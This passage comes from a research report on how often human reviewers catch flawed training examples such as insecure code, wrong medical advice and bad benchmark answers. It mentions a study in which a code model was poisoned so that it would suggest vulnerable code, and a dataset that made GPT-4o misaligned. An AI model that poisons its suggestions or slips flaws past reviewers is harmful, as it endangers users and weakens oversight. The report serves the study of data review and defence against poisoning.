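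Adding a checklist to the instruction had no measurable benefit. One group of 35 received the instruction with a list of 22 security questions, and another group of 41 received a list of seven chosen to suit the code. Both lists contained items that pointed to the two flaws. In each group 46% found the logged password, the same as with the instruction alone. The share who found the MD5 flaw was slightly lower with the long list (57%) and slightly higher with the short one (68%, which the paper's table misprints as 61%), but neither difference was statistically significant.

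The participants' explanations suggest why. Participants who missed the logged password when given no instruction mostly said they had been concentrating on other aspects of the code or had overlooked the line. People who missed MD5 more often said they lacked the knowledge, and one who had a checklist wrote that they had thought MD5 "was a good choice". An instruction can change what reviewers look for, but a reviewer who believes MD5 is safe can still approve it.

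The warning in the 2021 experiment was more specific than the instruction in 2022. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code definitely contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had not found it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Eight of those who still missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

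Many developers may believe that they already look for security problems. In the survey *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), most developers did not mention security when asked what they focus on in a review, but when the researchers brought it up, they said they always consider it. An indirect prompt seems to be less effective than a direct request to look for security flaws. In *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, researchers primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in terms of one of three identities before they reviewed code. The priming made no significant difference, and the developers' attention to security was "intermittent".

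### Experience and false alarms

Neither of these experiments included code without a vulnerability, so their false-alarm rates are unknown. This matters most for the reviewers who were told to look for security problems. They may well have objected to more safe code too, and some of the rise in their catch rate could come from a greater readiness to complain.

In a study published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. According to the summary in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017), no reviewer found every vulnerability, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones (a correlation of 0.39). Some reviewers therefore probably found more vulnerabilities partly because they reported more problems overall. The correlation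 is far from perfect, though, so some reviewers must also have been better at telling safe code from unsafe code.

More experienced developers did not do significantly better in that study, and years of professional experience did not significantly predict who caught the flaws in the two later experiments. In 2021, people who reviewed code often and who said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code did better. Someone hiring reviewers for a dataset would probably learn more from a short test with planted vulnerabilities than from applicants' CVs.

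Specialists may do much better. While preparing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to review the code, and each found both flaws before reading the checklist. Two people are too few to estimate a catch rate, and the engineers knew that security was the subject, but their result shows that the flaws could be found from the code alone.

### Developers who accept code from an AI assistant

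Programmers now get much of their code from AI models, and researchers have studied how closely they check it. These studies are less direct evidence about dataset review because the developers were trying to finish a program and had other reasons to accept a suggestion.

The study closest to the insecure-code experiment is *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a code model on insecure snippets so that it would suggest vulnerable code for three tasks: encrypting social security numbers, querying a database and looking up an internet address. They then gave the tasks to 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten could ask the poisoned model to write code from a description in English, ten used it only to complete lines they had started, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not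 tell the participants that the model was poisoned or that the study was about security.

The researchers checked each person's code for four specific flaws. Of the ten developers who could ask for whole snippets, between seven and nine accepted the model's insecure suggestion in each case. In exit interviews, they said they mainly inspected the code's logic and submitted it if the output was what they expected.

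Developers who had no tool also wrote insecure code, so the poisoned suggestions did not cause every flaw. In the internet-address task, only two of these ten developers wrote code with the flaw, compared with seven who used the code generator. But in the database task, nine of the ten wrote code open to SQL injection. Participants were more confident about this task than the others because they used SQL regularly at work. Reviewers are unlikely to be suspicious of a pattern in someone else's code if they write it every day themselves.

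Twelve of the 30 participants were security specialists, and Oh and colleagues conclude that they were not necessarily better at handling the poisoned suggestions. With the code generator, the four specialists accepted 11 of 16 insecure suggestions and the six other developers accepted 22 of 24, but with line completion, the specialists accepted more than the others did. These groups are tiny, and a developer can notice a flaw and still accept it. One specialist saw that the model had suggested a fixed encryption key and tried to replace it with a random one, but ran into errors, ran short of time and went back to the fixed key. That specialist would have caught the flaw if the task had only been to flag it.

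*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) recounts a widely cited experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were also more likely to believe it was secure. A similar study of students by Sandoval and colleagues, however, found no increase in serious security bugs. For review, the misplaced confidence in Perry's study is the more worrying finding, because people who feel sure that code is secure have little reason to inspect it.

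More recent work does not show that developers have become much more careful. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 coding sessions with AI assistants. Two of the 14 participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned, but only one did so by reading the code. That participant noticed that the AI's code for updating a user profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's account. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it named some. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

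Programmers do better with ordinary mistakes, at least when asked to judge whether an answer is right. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, pairs of answers to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. One answer in each pair was from ChatGPT and the other was written by a person. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, or roughly four minutes per pair. They could run code and search the web, but not use Stack Overflow itself. They caught 61% of the incorrect ChatGPT answers.

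Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical and thorough explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Yet participants' familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to whether they missed the errors. The study is small, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Later models make fewer of the kinds of mistakes these programmers caught, so reviewers today would probably catch a smaller share of fluent wrong answers than the figure suggests.

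### Reviewing the insecure-code dataset

None of these experiments used the 6,000 examples that misaligned GPT-4o. A reviewer of that dataset would have two advantages over the reviewers in these experiments. The snippets are short, so there is less harmless code around each flaw than in the 140 to 160 lines that the Java reviewers read. Nearly every example is also flawed, so a programmer who noticed SQL injection in one answer and an insecure file permission in another would soon start looking for vulnerabilities, even if nobody had asked them to. The second advantage would largely disappear if someone mixed the same examples into a large collection of sound code.

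Other differences make the task harder. A short snippet often doesn't show where its input comes from, which the Java reviewers could see. The code runs, neither the request nor the answer mentions a security problem, and the reviewer's instructions may not mention one either. A reviewer asked to remove "wrong or harmful" answers might reasonably approve a function that returns the right orders. That reviewer's situation would be more like that of the 33 people who were told nothing about security than that of the 41 who were told about it.

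The most similar task that researchers have tested is a short quiz in a survey that Oh and colleagues ran before their laboratory study. They showed 238 people two code snippets and asked them to identify the vulnerable lines. Most were computer science students, but 83% had worked as paid programmers and 69% had taken a university course in security. 41.2% found the flaw in the snippet that managed encryption keys badly, and 18.5% found the flaw in the snippet that misused a standard encryption method. Both rates are low, given that participants knew each snippet contained a vulnerability.

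Only 8.4% found both flaws, compared with the 7.6% expected if success on one snippet were unrelated to success on the other. People who caught one flaw were therefore hardly better than average at catching the other. Because security knowledge in this group was patchy, a reviewer's score on a few familiar vulnerabilities may say little about their catch rate on a dataset with many kinds. Automated security scanners and AI models can complement human review. *Secure Coding with AI* (Sami, 2025) found that language models' rate of detecting and repairing flaws in real ChatGPT code rose from roughly 50% to between 75% and 80% in the year to September 2025.

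The share of programmers who noticed a flaw without being told to look for security problems ranged from 3% to 65%, and it was 21% or lower for three of the four flaws. Among programmers who were told to look, or who knew that a flaw was present, it ranged from 19% to 81%. In the 2022 experiment, which compared separate groups on the same code, the range with an instruction was 46% to 61%, but this covers only two flaws. With each flaw weighted equally, the average is about 28% without an instruction and 47% with one. Those averages are reasonable starting points for a dataset whose mix of vulnerabilities is unknown. Even uninstructed reviewers might catch the majority of flaws if most were textbook SQL injection, but they would catch almost none if most were like the logged password.

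## How often do doctors and other experts notice bad advice?

Programmers can test a suspicious function by running it, but someone checking medical or financial advice has to know that it is wrong or look it up. The best evidence on how often experts notice bad advice comes from medicine, where doctors caught about a third of the flawed texts in one study and more than 70% in another. The studies gave doctors different tasks, which probably explains much of the gap.

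### Doctors answering patients' messages

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* that resembled the job of reviewing AI-written health advice. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 patient messages in a simulation. An AI model had drafted a reply to every message, and the doctors could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained false statements or harmful omissions.

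On average, the doctors left 66.6% of the flawed drafts uncorrected. Only one of the 20 doctors fixed all four. For each one, at least 13 doctors (65%) missed the flaw, so the four must have been about equally hard to catch, and a single unusually well-hidden error would not explain the average.

Like the subtly wrong health answers that misaligned GPT-4o, the drafts were fluent AI replies to questions from people without medical training. But the doctors were preparing replies for patients rather than reviewing training data, and a doctor who noticed a problem but thought it too small to fix would have counted as missing it. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. PcMED Project gives no figure for unnecessary changes to the 14 sound drafts, so the doctors' false-alarm rate is unknown.

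### Doctors looking for a planted error

In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) asked doctors only to find and correct errors. The collection has 3,848 clinical notes, which describe a patient's symptoms, tests and treatment. Just over half contain one planted error, and the rest contain none. Most of the notes come from medical exam questions. People with medical training wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the description of the patient's case. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Medical students altered half of these, and each alteration had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

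Two doctors annotated 569 notes from the test set. They decided whether each note contained an error, pointed to the sentence and suggested a correction. One doctor was right about whether there was an error 80% of the time, and the other 72%. The researchers also tested several AI models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. The catch rates varied with the kind of error:

| Planted error | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | o1-preview |
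|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 72% | 97% |
| Next step in care | 83% | 69% | 93% |
| Treatment | 72% | 73% | 93% |
| Choice of drug | 80% | 82% | 96% |
| Organism causing the disease | 73% | 43% | 100% |

The last row is based on very few notes, because the test set has only 18 errors of that kind. Weighted by how common each kind of error is in the test set, the overall catch rates are about 81% and 71% for the doctors and 95% for o1-preview.

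Ben Abacha and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but they can be estimated from the other figures. In the test set, 51.3% of notes contain an error. If the doctors' notes had the same mix, then Doctor 1's accuracy of 79.6% must equal 0.513 × 0.81 + 0.487 × (1 − *f*), where 0.81 is the share of errors Doctor 1 caught and *f* is the false-alarm rate. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 22%. The same calculation gives about 28% for Doctor 2 and 62% for o1-preview. The model caught nearly all the errors partly because it also flagged most of the correct notes. It dates from 2024, so neither its detection rate nor its false-alarm rate is strong evidence about current models.

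Deleting every note that Doctor 1 flagged would cut the share of bad notes from 51% to about 20%, and deleting every note that Doctor 2 flagged would cut it to about 30%. Either deletion would also remove more than a fifth of the good notes.

The doctors flagged some flawed notes by luck, because they had objected to the wrong sentence. By the same weighting, each doctor pointed to the right sentence in only about 66% of the flawed notes. Doctor 1 often chose the wrong sentence in the real hospital notes, judging correctly whether there was an error in 76% of them but getting the sentence right in only 42%. An objection to the wrong sentence would still remove a bad example from a dataset, but a reviewer who objects to sound sentences will do so in good examples too, which probably caused many of the false alarms.

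These doctors may have done so much better than those who answered patients because they knew their only task was to find errors, and because about half of their notes contained one, compared with fewer than a quarter of the AI drafts. The errors were also different. A planted diagnosis often contradicts symptoms described a few lines earlier, so a careful reader can find it by checking the note against itself, but an omission creates no such contradiction. The two studies cannot separate these explanations. In the code-review experiments, however, telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the catch rate from 12% to 54% on identical code, so the difference in task alone could account for a gap of this size.

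The subtly wrong advice about nosebleeds has features of both settings. A developer would presumably tell a reviewer to look for errors, as in *MEDEC*. But the answer doesn't contradict itself, and the reviewer would have no test results to check it against.

### Readers without medical training

Most raters know much less medicine than these doctors. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them, and had a language model answer them too. Four practising physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. The researchers chose 30 answers that the physicians had found accurate, 30 that they had not, and 30 by HealthTap's doctors. In each experiment, about 100 members of the public each saw ten of these answers, chosen at random.

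When participants didn't know who had written an answer, they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies. They also said they would probably follow the advice. The inaccurate answers were as easy to understand as the accurate ones (4.56 and 4.53 on a five-point scale), so clumsy writing did not reveal which answers were inaccurate. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were roughly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

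These ratings can't be turned into a catch rate, because participants didn't have to approve or reject anything. The comparison with doctors also partly measures style. HealthTap's doctors wrote hurriedly, some of their replies contain typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. The bad advice may have compared well only because participants marked the doctors down for their writing. Even so, a person who finds inaccurate advice as convincing as a doctor's reply is unlikely to delete it from a dataset.

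Evidence about financial advice is less direct. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and Sanz-Cruzado, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which 64 people consulted AI advisers. The AI advisers often matched human ones at finding out what clients wanted, but could struggle when a client's needs conflicted. Their advice influenced what people did, with clear failures in some cases. The study is evidence about whether clients act on AI advice, but it doesn't measure how often a professional would have rejected that advice, which depends on knowing the client as well as the product.

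### Nine major errors in a manuscript

Some journal editors have tested their expert reviewers by planting errors in papers. Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three reports of randomised trials, then sent the reports to reviewers for the *BMJ*. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal approached 607 reviewers and removed the original authors' names.

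*Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. They caught 29% to 33% of the errors, close to the rate for doctors editing AI drafts.

Reviewers differed a good deal from one another. If every reviewer had independently had a 29% chance of catching each error, the number of errors found per reviewer would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4. For one of the papers, it was 1.9. Some reviewers must therefore have been consistently better or more thorough than others, so a developer who hired one at random could get much better or worse results than the average.

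A journal can tolerate a low catch rate per error because it makes one decision about the whole paper. A reviewer who catches 29% of errors would have about a 95% chance of noticing at least one of nine independent errors, and one may be enough to reject the paper. A bad example in a fine-tuning dataset may contain only one mistake, so the reviewer has only one chance to notice a problem. However, an error should be easier to spot in a two-paragraph answer than in a long, technical trial report.

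The reviewers had not rushed either. In a *BMJ* training trial covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers who received no training spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript, and those who did spent 117, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

That review pooled four randomised trials of workshops, self-teaching packages, mentoring and feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers in total. None of these measurably improved the reviewers' reports. This finding is tentative because the trials differed widely and the pooled estimate was imprecise. The trials also measured the overall quality of reports rather than the number of errors found. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* describes similar results from earlier work, in which training and mentoring had little effect and reviewers' performance even declined with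 time. It suggests that people may start reviewing too late in their careers to learn a new way of reading.

Reviewers are even worse at noticing omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These deficiencies occurred naturally, so the low detection rates in the planted-error experiment are not simply due to the errors being artificial.

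AI models also miss many errors in manuscripts. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims, then asked five models to find them. The best, GPT 5, included the right passage among its top ten suggestions for 39.1% of the errors and among its top three for 19.2%. Models have improved greatly since, but the result suggests that human reviewers missed errors partly because papers are long and dense.

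### Errors that remain after experts have checked

Audits of real datasets offer a check on planted-error experiments, which are artificial. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a test of 2,500 very hard questions for AI models, mostly in academic subjects, which experts reviewed before its release. The paper of the same name (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers averaged three to five minutes per question and did not have to verify a written solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

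The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam later put expert disagreement with the test at 15.4%. The research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to audit the biology and chemistry questions, and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many answers were wrong, though not all of the 73% that were revised or left uncertain, since some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer and others repaired notation. One question asked how often a large model would accept text proposed by a helper model if the two models were identical. The correct answer is exactly 1, but the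 official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds of tiny numerical differences in how computer chips calculate.

Like the figures from OpenAI's audit of "flawless" answers, the 15.4% and 29% describe approved items only, so they are not miss rates. To calculate a miss rate, write *r* for the bad share after review, with *b* for the bad share before it and *f* for the false-alarm rate as earlier:

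miss rate = (1 − *f*) × [*r* / (1 − *r*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

The brackets hold the odds that an item is bad after and before review. Suppose 18% of the approved questions in some subject are wrong and the reviewers rejected no good ones. If 18% of the submitted questions were also wrong, the reviewers missed all of the bad ones. If 30% were wrong, they missed about 51%, and if 60% were wrong, they missed about 15%.

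Before review, the submissions to *Humanity's Last Exam* may well have had an unusually high share of wrong answers, because the organisers wanted questions that AI models failed. A question with a wrong official answer easily meets that requirement, since a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. The reviewers may therefore have caught more wrong answers than the audits suggest.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an older test, taking 100 from each of its 57 subjects. More than 9% had an error. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, they estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. In virology, 57% of the rechecked questions had errors. The official answer to one, about preventing Ebola outbreaks, was to send in American and European army teams.

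The 6.49% is closer to the share of bad questions before expert review than after it, although people often cite these numbers as failures of expert review. Students had collected the questions from free online sources, and many of the errors look like accidents in copying. Some of the virology questions with wrong answers were easy, such as one asking for the word for a disease that spreads globally, and any virologist who read them would have noticed the errors.

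Peer review provides a newer example. According to figures cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by the computer science conferences NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. The miss rate is again unknown, but reviewers let through errors that they could have caught with a web search and no expertise. Naito also cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. Despite their added experience, the same examiners then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

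### When experts disagree about what is wrong

All the catch rates above depend on a gold label, and experts do not always agree on one. Audits of *Humanity's Last Exam* produced three different rates using three definitions of error, and none is obviously the true error rate. In biology, chemistry and health, Phan and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count. FutureHouse counted conflicts with the published literature and found a rate of 29% for biology and chemistry.

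Agreement between reviewers also varies by subject. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check the same questions in five error-prone subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether a question had an error was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Roughly half the virology questions had errors. At that rate, kappa would be 0.67 if each annotator were right about 91% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated. If they tended to make the same mistakes, they were less accurate than that.

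Medical advice is also hard to judge because much of it is neither right nor wrong. One note in *MEDEC* describes a 50-year-old woman with heartburn, a lump in her throat and a low blood count. Her doctors test her stool for hidden blood, which the gold label treats as an error because they should have referred her for an endoscopy. Doctor 2 approved the note, while Doctor 1 thought the patient needed a test for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancers, because of an earlier biopsy. Both verdicts are wrong by the gold label, which comes from an exam question with one best answer. In a real clinic, a stool test might be a second-best step that few colleagues would call bad advice.

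Shekar and colleagues asked physicians whether each AI answer was accurate, and the physicians could reply "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" went into the low-accuracy group, though no physician had called it wrong. Some of the "inaccurate" advice that the public trusted may therefore have been only incomplete. The published rules are also unclear about an answer that three physicians accept and one rejects. Its points total is high enough for the accurate group, but the written definition of that group allows no rejections.

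Uncertain labels tend to make reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose 100 examples are labelled bad, but 20 of them are defensible and a reviewer approves all 20. If the reviewer catches 60 of the others, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Wrong labels affect AI models' scores in the same way. After Zhai and colleagues revised the wording or answers of some questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5.2's score on those questions rose from 14% to 52%. Many of the answers originally marked wrong were correct answers to questions with a wrong key, or reasonable answers to badly worded questions.

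Unsettled cases are harder for someone cleaning a dataset. Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions as uncertain, mostly in fields such as engineering and the humanities, where their experts often could not establish whether an answer was right. In mathematics and biology, the experts could usually decide, and often decided that the answer was wrong. More than 10% of the professional law questions that Gema and colleagues rechecked had errors. The questions are also based on US law with no mention of it, so a reviewer from another country could in good faith reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

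### Catch rates by domain

| Reviewer and task | Catch rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors searching notes for an error | 71–81% | Two doctors, planted errors |
| Doctors editing AI replies to patients | about 33% | 20 doctors, four flawed drafts |
| Scientists reviewing trial reports, per major error | 29–33% | 418 to 522 reviewers per paper |
| Scientists noticing missing information in trial reports | about 20% | Natural defects |
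| Financial advisers and lawyers | 33–81% (assumed) | Borrowed from medicine |

Doctors plausibly notice between 33% and 81% of bad medical advice. Reaching the upper figure requires a doctor who is looking for errors and expects to find them often, and it comes with false alarms on more than a fifth of the good examples. The lower figure is more likely for a doctor who is working through fluent answers and has come to trust them. The upper limit is less certain than the lower one because the higher figures come from only two doctors.

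The range for finance and law is an assumption. Like a doctor, a financial adviser has to judge whether advice suits a particular person, often from a few lines about them. The error in the Wang dataset's claim about genetic data and insurance is about which kinds of insurer a single US statute covers, and a competent lawyer from a different specialty might not know this. For law, the upper end of the range is probably too high unless the reviewer practises in the right field and jurisdiction or has time to look up the statute.

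## Why do reviewers pass errors they could have recognised?

Lack of knowledge explains some of what OpenAI's contractors and others missed, but it can't explain all of it. Programmers caught far more flaws when researchers told them to look for security problems, though the instruction taught them nothing about security. A nurse might approve the advice to take aspirin before a sauna because they don't know that aspirin slows clotting, but a nurse who does know might also approve it, despite a moment's doubt, because the answer reads well and the previous fifty were fine.

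### Suspicion and the bar for flagging

Signal detection theory, from psychology, separates these two causes. In this theory, every example arouses some amount of suspicion, and the reviewer flags an example when the suspicion exceeds a fixed bar. Suspicion varies among both good and bad examples, so an oddly phrased good answer can arouse more of it than a smooth bad one. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a spread of 1 for both kinds of example. It averages 0 for good examples, and its average for bad ones is the reviewer's sensitivity, written *d′*. Sensitivity is 0 if the reviewer can't tell good from bad, and higher if they can.

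Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 1.5 and sets the bar at 0.75, halfway between the average suspicion for good examples and the average for bad ones. The reviewer misses a bad example only if its suspicion is more than 0.75 below the bad average, which happens 23% of the time, so the catch rate is 77%. The reviewer wrongly flags a good example if its suspicion is more than 0.75 above the good average, which also happens 23% of the time. If the reviewer raises the bar to 1.5, the false-alarm rate falls to 7%, but the miss rate more than doubles to 50%, even though the reviewer is no worse at telling bad examples from good ones.

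Sensitivity can also be calculated from the catch and false-alarm rates, as *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z*(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. The two doctors who searched clinical notes for planted errors had sensitivities of about 1.65 and 1.1, and o1-preview had a sensitivity of about 1.3. These figures are rough because the false-alarm rates are estimates. But o1-preview caught 95% of the errors, more than either doctor, even though its sensitivity was between theirs. If the more sensitive doctor had flagged 62% of the correct notes, the estimated rate for o1-preview, the theory predicts that the doctor would have caught about 97% of the errors.

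People differ in how suspicious something must look before they flag it. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants threw away 66% of phishing emails and 22% of genuine ones, and wanted more information about another 8% and 7%, respectively. Counting those requests as flags raises the catch rate to 74% and the false-alarm rate to 29%, but sensitivity, the ability to tell phishing from genuine email, is about 1.2 either way. Participants who did better on phishing emails tended to do worse on genuine ones (a correlation of −0.29). If they had differed mainly in skill, the same people would have done better on both. Anyone who approves or rejects training examples also has to choose a threshold, even if nobody has told them where it should be.

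### When bad examples are rare

The best place for the bar depends on the bad share, *b*. A reviewer who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible should set it where an example is equally likely to be good or bad:

bar = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *b*)/*b*] / *d′*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a sensitivity of 1.5, this gives:

| Bad share | Best bar | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
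|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.81 | 1% | under 0.01% | 99% |
| 20% | 1.67 | 43% | 5% | 85% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 95% | −1.21 | 99.7% | 89% | 95% |

When 1% of the examples are bad, the reviewer who makes the fewest mistakes approves nearly everything and misses 99% of the bad examples. This strategy only makes sense if approving a bad example is no worse than deleting a good one. Someone cleaning a fine-tuning dataset would usually consider approving a bad example worse, but reviewers may not know that.

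Real people shift their bar in the same direction. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Later studies found that sensitivity stays about the same when targets are rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). People demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner.

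Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. In the clinic, where cancer was rare, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites this study as evidence that trained radiologists are susceptible to the low-prevalence effect, along with similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

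In one of their own experiments, Kunar's team showed people without medical training a set of mammograms, 4% of which had a cancer. The team falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without. The false feedback seems to have made people more willing to report cancer without making them better at recognising it.

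If sensitivity stays constant as targets become rare, a rise in the miss rate from 7% to 30% corresponds to raising the bar by 0.95. If the reviewer in the worked example raised the bar by the same amount, from 0.75 to 1.70, the catch rate would fall from 77% to 42% and the false-alarm rate from 23% to 4%. These rates are a reasonable guess for a batch with 1% bad examples, but they rest on the assumption that people reading text behave like people searching images.

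It also assumes that the effect occurs without feedback, which a data reviewer rarely gets, and the evidence on this conflicts. Patrick Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. With feedback after each display, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, they missed no more when targets were rare but raised more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking something. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, also gave no feedback, but their participants missed more targets when 10% of displays had one than when 50% did. Targets in 20% of displays may not be rare enough to produce the effect without feedback.

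In a batch with 1% bad examples, a reviewer who catches 50% of the bad examples and wrongly flags 7% of the good ones will flag about 14 good examples for every bad one. If a supervisor restores most of the flagged examples, the reviewer will probably learn from that feedback to flag less.

Rare kinds of error are harder to catch even when errors in general are not rare. In a game about airport screening, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports more misses for whichever type of target was rarer, although the overall rate of targets stayed the same. Vaguely defined targets are also easier to miss. In one experiment in *How did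 I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for others they knew only by category. When the category targets were the rarer ones, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. Reviewers looking for "anything wrong or harmful" are searching for a very broad category, and a dataset could contain hundreds of kinds of error that each appear once or twice.

### When almost every example is bad

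The same shift helps a reviewer whose batch is almost all bad. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* notes that people searching for common targets raise more false alarms, but such a batch has few good examples to reject by mistake. When 95% of the examples are bad, the reviewer in the table should flag nearly everything.

The reviewer first has to notice the problem, and will probably start by assuming that the data is mostly sound. Even a reviewer who is cautious about flagging should notice fairly quickly. With a sensitivity of 1.5 and a flagging threshold of 2.25, a reviewer flags only 1% of good examples but 23% of bad ones, so a batch of bad examples that was supposed to be clean would have more than one answer in five flagged. A reviewer without the relevant knowledge would not get this warning.

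### Long sessions and wandering minds

People watching for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them as a session goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic experiments used signals that quickly disappeared. A radiologist can look at an image for as long as they like, and a data reviewer can reread a sentence. A moment's inattention therefore matters less for a data reviewer than for someone watching a radar screen.

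Motivation also seems to matter. Kunar's team cite research suggesting that the decline may not occur in real mammography, where readers have a strong reason to care. The team also found that untrained people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. A contractor reviewing thousands of answers about car maintenance has less reason to care, so some decline seems likely, but these studies don't give a rate that would apply to text.

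Boredom may cause much of the prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people complete 1,420 searches each and, after one in four searches, asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and they missed more targets when their minds wandered. In most of the analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, though the researchers think rarity probably also has a smaller direct effect. A batch with 1% bad examples would produce long, dull runs of good answers. In a batch that is almost all bad, a reviewer who recognises the errors has more to keep them alert, and a lapse matters less because the next example is probably bad too.

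Some misses seem unavoidable even in easy tasks. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people searching for a T among Ls reliably miss 5–10% of clearly visible targets. These misses are largely random, in that missing a target once tends not to change the chance of missing it again in the same display. If reading is similar, a single reviewer would catch at most 90–95% of bad examples, however much they knew.

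### Confident wording

Reviewers are also less suspicious of answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative and persuasive tone or a cautious and uncertain one. Raters recruited through Prolific marked factual errors in the outputs and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

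The table's last column shows the highest catch rate possible given the other two figures, assuming every error the raters marked was real.

| Tone | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

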